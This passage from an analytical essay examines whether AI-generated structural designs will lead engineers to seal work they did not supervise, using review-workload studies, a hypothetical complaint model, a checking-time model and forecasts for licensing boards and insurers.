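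*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were likewise less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. The same review reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a language model even when it was wrong. An engineer has more time than a radiologist and can recalculate a beam, so these effects may not be the same size in engineering. But an engineer with 3,000 designs would be tempted to skip the recalculation.

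AI can also improve human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court cases with an assistant that cited its sources were more accurate than without it and took 24 to 34 percent less time, depending on the legal requirement. The citations let them check each claim quickly. A structural design could allow similar checks by linking every load to a page of the soil report or a photograph, but an engineer would have no link to follow for a load the AI left out.

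Workload also affects review, and the best recent evidence comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

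So reviewers kept checking a few changes carefully and approved more of the others with little scrutiny, rather than giving every change a little less attention. An engineer with too many designs might do the same, and a board that happened to ask about one of the carefully checked designs would find nothing wrong.

The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, so the thinner review did no obvious damage, though the reversal rate may not reflect faults that take time to cause harm. The comparison with engineering is also loose, because no law required the programmers to direct the work they approved, and undoing a bad code change costs far less than replacing a bad foundation.

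That company responded in part by expanding automated review from 19 percent of changes to 84 percent. Engineering firms can now buy automated review too. Structure magazine's *AI Plan Checking for Structural Engineers* (2026) is a seminar sponsored by a company that sells AI plan checking, and *Structured AI* (2026) describes a product that marks code violations for a reviewer to accept or reject.

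Such tools catch many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer found 71. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. The missing driveway on the retaining wall was also an omission. Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026), in *AEC-Bench*, had older models look for errors in real construction documents, and the models often failed because they couldn't find the right sheet. Newer models are better at this. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra did almost as well with a set of about 30 pages as with only the relevant ones.

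### A hypothetical year of seals

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer who works 1,800 hours a year and spends 12 hours on each design can seal 150 designs a year. An engineer who works the same hours but seals 3,000 AI-generated designs has 36 minutes for each.

Suppose 4 percent of the first engineer's sealed designs are defective and 5 percent of the defects bring a complaint. That engineer seals six defective designs a year and receives 0.3 complaints, or about one every three years. If the AI-generated designs are defective half as often, the high-volume engineer still seals 60 defective designs a year and receives three complaints.

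| Seals a year | Time for each | Defective | Defects that bring a complaint | Complaints a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12 hours | 4% | 5% | 0.3 |
| 750 | 2.4 hours | 2% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 36 minutes | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 36 minutes | 4% | 5% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 36 minutes | 0.2% | 5% | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 36 minutes | 2% | 0.5% | 0.3 |

The second row uses Dram's estimate, in which software does the drafting and the engineer keeps the other fifth of the 12 hours.

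The number of complaints is the number of designs sealed times the defect rate times the share of defects that lead to a complaint. Volume can change the most. It rises twentyfold here, so the AI designs would have to be defective a twentieth as often to cancel the increase. The complaint rate is the least certain input because nobody knows how many defects go unreported. If one defect in 200 led to a complaint instead of one in 20, the high-volume engineer would look no different to the board from the careful one.

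If complaints arise independently, the high-volume engineer, with three expected complaints a year, has only about a 5 percent chance of a year without one, compared with 74 percent for the careful engineer. This counts against the forecast that stampers will mostly escape discipline, because sealing so many designs makes an engineer easier to find.

Even then, 57 of the 60 defective designs bring no complaint, and neither do the 2,940 sound ones. A board that investigates only the three projects that drew complaints may punish the engineer lightly and never learn about the rest. If those projects are in three states, each board might see only one complaint, because the database that boards share is for disciplinary actions, not complaints.

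At $100 a seal, a $5,000 fine equals the fees from 50 seals, or 30 hours of work at 36 minutes each. If all three complaints ended in such fines, they would take 5 percent of the engineer's $300,000 in fees, which looks like a small price for stamping.

A fee of $100 for 36 minutes is about $167 an hour, so a structural engineer who can charge $150 an hour for ordinary design work would gain little by switching to stamping. The profit comes from spending less time on each seal. At six minutes a seal, the fee comes to $1,000 an hour.

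An engineer's motive for plan stamping depends on the fee and the minutes actually spent, while the risk of being disciplined rises with the complaint rate. The size of a flat fine matters less than these factors, but a fine for every seal would matter a great deal. At Hawaii's minimum of $500 per violation, fines for 3,000 seals would total $1.5 million if the board could prove every violation.

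### Does the threat of discipline make checking worthwhile?

The independent researcher Lijo has worked out how long someone should spend checking an AI's draft. In the model in Lijo (2026), *Counting the Bandages*, *q* is the chance that the draft has a serious defect, *k* is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, *r* is the time to repair it, and *c* is the cost of letting it through, measured in minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than a threshold:

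*q₀* = *k* ÷ (*c* − *r*)

When the AI's defect rate *q* is above the threshold *q₀*, the best checking time is *k* × ln(*q* ÷ *q₀*). Someone who checks for that long lets defects through at the rate *q₀*, whatever the value of *q*. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but not safer, unless it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile, or the cost of a missed defect or the difficulty of finding it also changes.

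Suppose an engineer's time is worth $150 an hour, 10 percent of the AI's drafts have a serious defect, and a defect takes an hour on average to find and half an hour to repair. Suppose also that a missed defect costs everyone involved $50,000 in total, which equals 20,000 minutes of the engineer's time. The engineer should then check each draft for about three and a half hours, until the chance that it still has an undetected defect falls to 0.3 percent. Halving the AI's error rate would save only 42 minutes. A 36-minute check would find about 45 percent of the defects.

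The result changes if the engineer counts only the penalties a board might impose. With a 5 percent chance of a complaint and a $5,000 fine, a missed defect costs the engineer an average of $250, or 100 minutes of work. The threshold rises to 86 percent, so checking is not worthwhile. If one complaint in ten also leads to a year's suspension, which costs the engineer $270,000 in lost work, the best checking time is about one minute.

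If half of all defects brought a complaint and the penalties stayed the same, the best time would be about two hours and 20 minutes. Multiplying the penalties by ten would have the same effect but would mean $50,000 fines and ten-year suspensions. Finding more defects is probably the more realistic way to deter stamping.

Most engineers surely have better reasons to check designs than the threat of discipline, such as avoiding lawsuits, protecting their reputation and not wanting anyone to get hurt. Very few can be deciding whether to check based on the disciplinary penalty. The claim that weak penalties let supervision lapse is therefore plausible only for a minority, as the small number of published cases would also suggest.

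An honest engineer can still check too little if they trust the AI too much. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of the drafts, instead of none. He did not test people, but the radiologists also saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones. An engineer whose first 50 AI designs were all fine might check the 51st too little.

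### Objections to the forecast

Construction demand limits how many designs need seals. If a region has 3,000 projects a year, the 20 careful engineers in the hypothetical would seal 120 defective designs and receive six complaints. One high-volume engineer would seal 60 and receive three, but might have supervised none of the 3,000 designs. The limit on demand is therefore a good reason to doubt that damage will grow twentyfold, but not that stamping will spread. If one engineer seals every project in the region, that engineer's blind spot, or the design program's, could also recur on all of them.

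AI may also make fewer mistakes than the drafters it replaces. This could already be true for some work, but Zheng and colleagues' results can't show whether it is, because they treated the human designers' files as the correct answers. If so, the public would benefit, but boards would hear about fewer improper seals, even though each would still be a breach of duty under the reasoning in *Duncan*.

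The most serious objection is that a session with an AI system can leave a dated record of every request and reply, while a conversation with a human drafter usually leaves no trace. North Carolina's board already expects engineers to keep their inputs. An investigator could use these records to see that an engineer spent four minutes on a foundation, or that nobody mentioned the driveway until after the engineer sealed the design. Comparing the number of seals with the hours in the logs would be one of the cheaper audits a board could run, because it would require little engineering judgement.

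Logs of how a design was prepared would weaken the premise that boards depend on complaints, but only if a board asks for them. An engineer who bought a finished design from a client or a freelancer would have no such logs, and their absence could count against the engineer in states that put the burden of proof on the licensee. An engineer can also approve each stage without reading it, so logs would probably be more useful for exposing engineers who did nothing than for confirming that the others understood the design.

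Insurers may act before boards do. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, reports that professional liability insurers are examining how design firms use AI, and that a firm may have to explain how it checks the work and show evidence. The lawyers Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin wrote in *AI Risks Leave Construction Contracts, Coverage Misaligned* (November 2026) that AI already did a real share of the work on construction projects, and that people often hadn't considered who would be liable for it.

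An insurer can raise the price of a policy without proving misconduct, so it can act much faster than a board. But it has no influence over uninsured engineers, and California, for example, does not require engineers to carry insurance. An engineer who sells stamps for $100 seems unlikely to buy an expensive policy.

*Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) describes an AI system that extracts information from building designs and runs it through code-checking software. It suggests that the system could help understaffed permit offices, particularly in rural areas. Better code checks would catch more bad designs, but they would not show who directed the work, and an engineer might review less carefully, expecting the permit office's software to find any mistakes.

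Engineers have also adapted to big increases in output before. Mondaq's *Navigating The AI Revolution* traces structural design from hand calculation in the 1960s to punch-card programs in the 1970s, computer-aided drafting in the 1980s and 1990s, and building models in the 2000s. In Case 90-6, NSPE's ethics panel approved sealing computer-drafted work if the engineer had prepared or directed it.

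The precedent is reassuring but hard to test. Maryland's published list begins only in 2012, and the cases from Texas, Oregon and California are more recent, so they cannot show whether plan stamping rose when engineers stopped drawing by hand. The programs that replaced hand drawing also mainly sped up work on decisions an engineer had made, whereas AI can now supply the decisions as well. The same Mondaq article warns that engineers who refuse to use AI may one day face malpractice claims. If so, firms will feel pressure to adopt it whether or not they have time to supervise it.

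### Four forecasts and their signs

The evidence allows at least four different outcomes, and several could happen at once in different parts of the profession.

| Forecast | What favours it | What would be a sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| More stamping | Sellers already offer AI drawings and stamps separately, and penalties are light | Random checks of sealed projects find more engineers with no record of directing the work |
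| A shift to documented review | North Carolina's guidelines and insurers' questions | Boards require a written evaluation, like New York's, for AI-generated designs |
| Stricter enforcement | Boards' warnings about misused seals, and New Jersey's bill | Boards open cases from audits and seal counts, without waiting for complaints |
| Responsibility moves to firms | Firms buy the software and deal with the insurers | A state lets a firm or software company answer for a design in place of an individual engineer |

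A rise in published plan stamping orders could come from more offences or from more investigators, so it would not show whether the first or the third forecast was right. Random checks would show which was right. Without them, the best clue would be how the cases began. If most still started with a client's complaint about a failed permit or a leaking roof, the boards would not have changed their methods.

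Stricter enforcement has the least support so far. Boards can act early, as Nebraska's board did when it removed licence numbers from its website. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Consumer Alert* (2026) is a joint warning with the state's engineering and architecture boards about freelancing websites. The architecture board's director mentioned "an alarming number of cases". But both measures concern people who misuse somebody else's seal. An engineer who stamps an AI design with a genuine seal would pass the licence check that the alert recommends.

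New Jersey's bill would require the state to write a model AI policy within six months and each licensing board to adopt it within about nine months after that. The bill had not passed either chamber by October 2026, according to Mondaq's *One AI Policy, Dozens Of Professions*. Because the policy would have to suit doctors and pharmacists as well as engineers, it may be too general to settle how an engineer must supervise a retaining wall design.

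Moving responsibility to firms would need the biggest change in the law. Boards already license some firms, but *Duncan* treated the duty that comes with a seal as one an engineer cannot delegate. Firms could still take on more responsibility in practice, by limiting how many designs each engineer seals or by paying for the insurance, while the engineer's name stays on the drawings.

Documented review seems most likely in larger firms, which have insurers, repeat clients and licences in several states to protect. Plan stamping seems most likely to increase on small residential jobs, where the client may need one permit, the fee is low, and the engineer may never deal with that client again. Both could grow for several years before any board's published orders showed it, because discipline can come long after the conduct.
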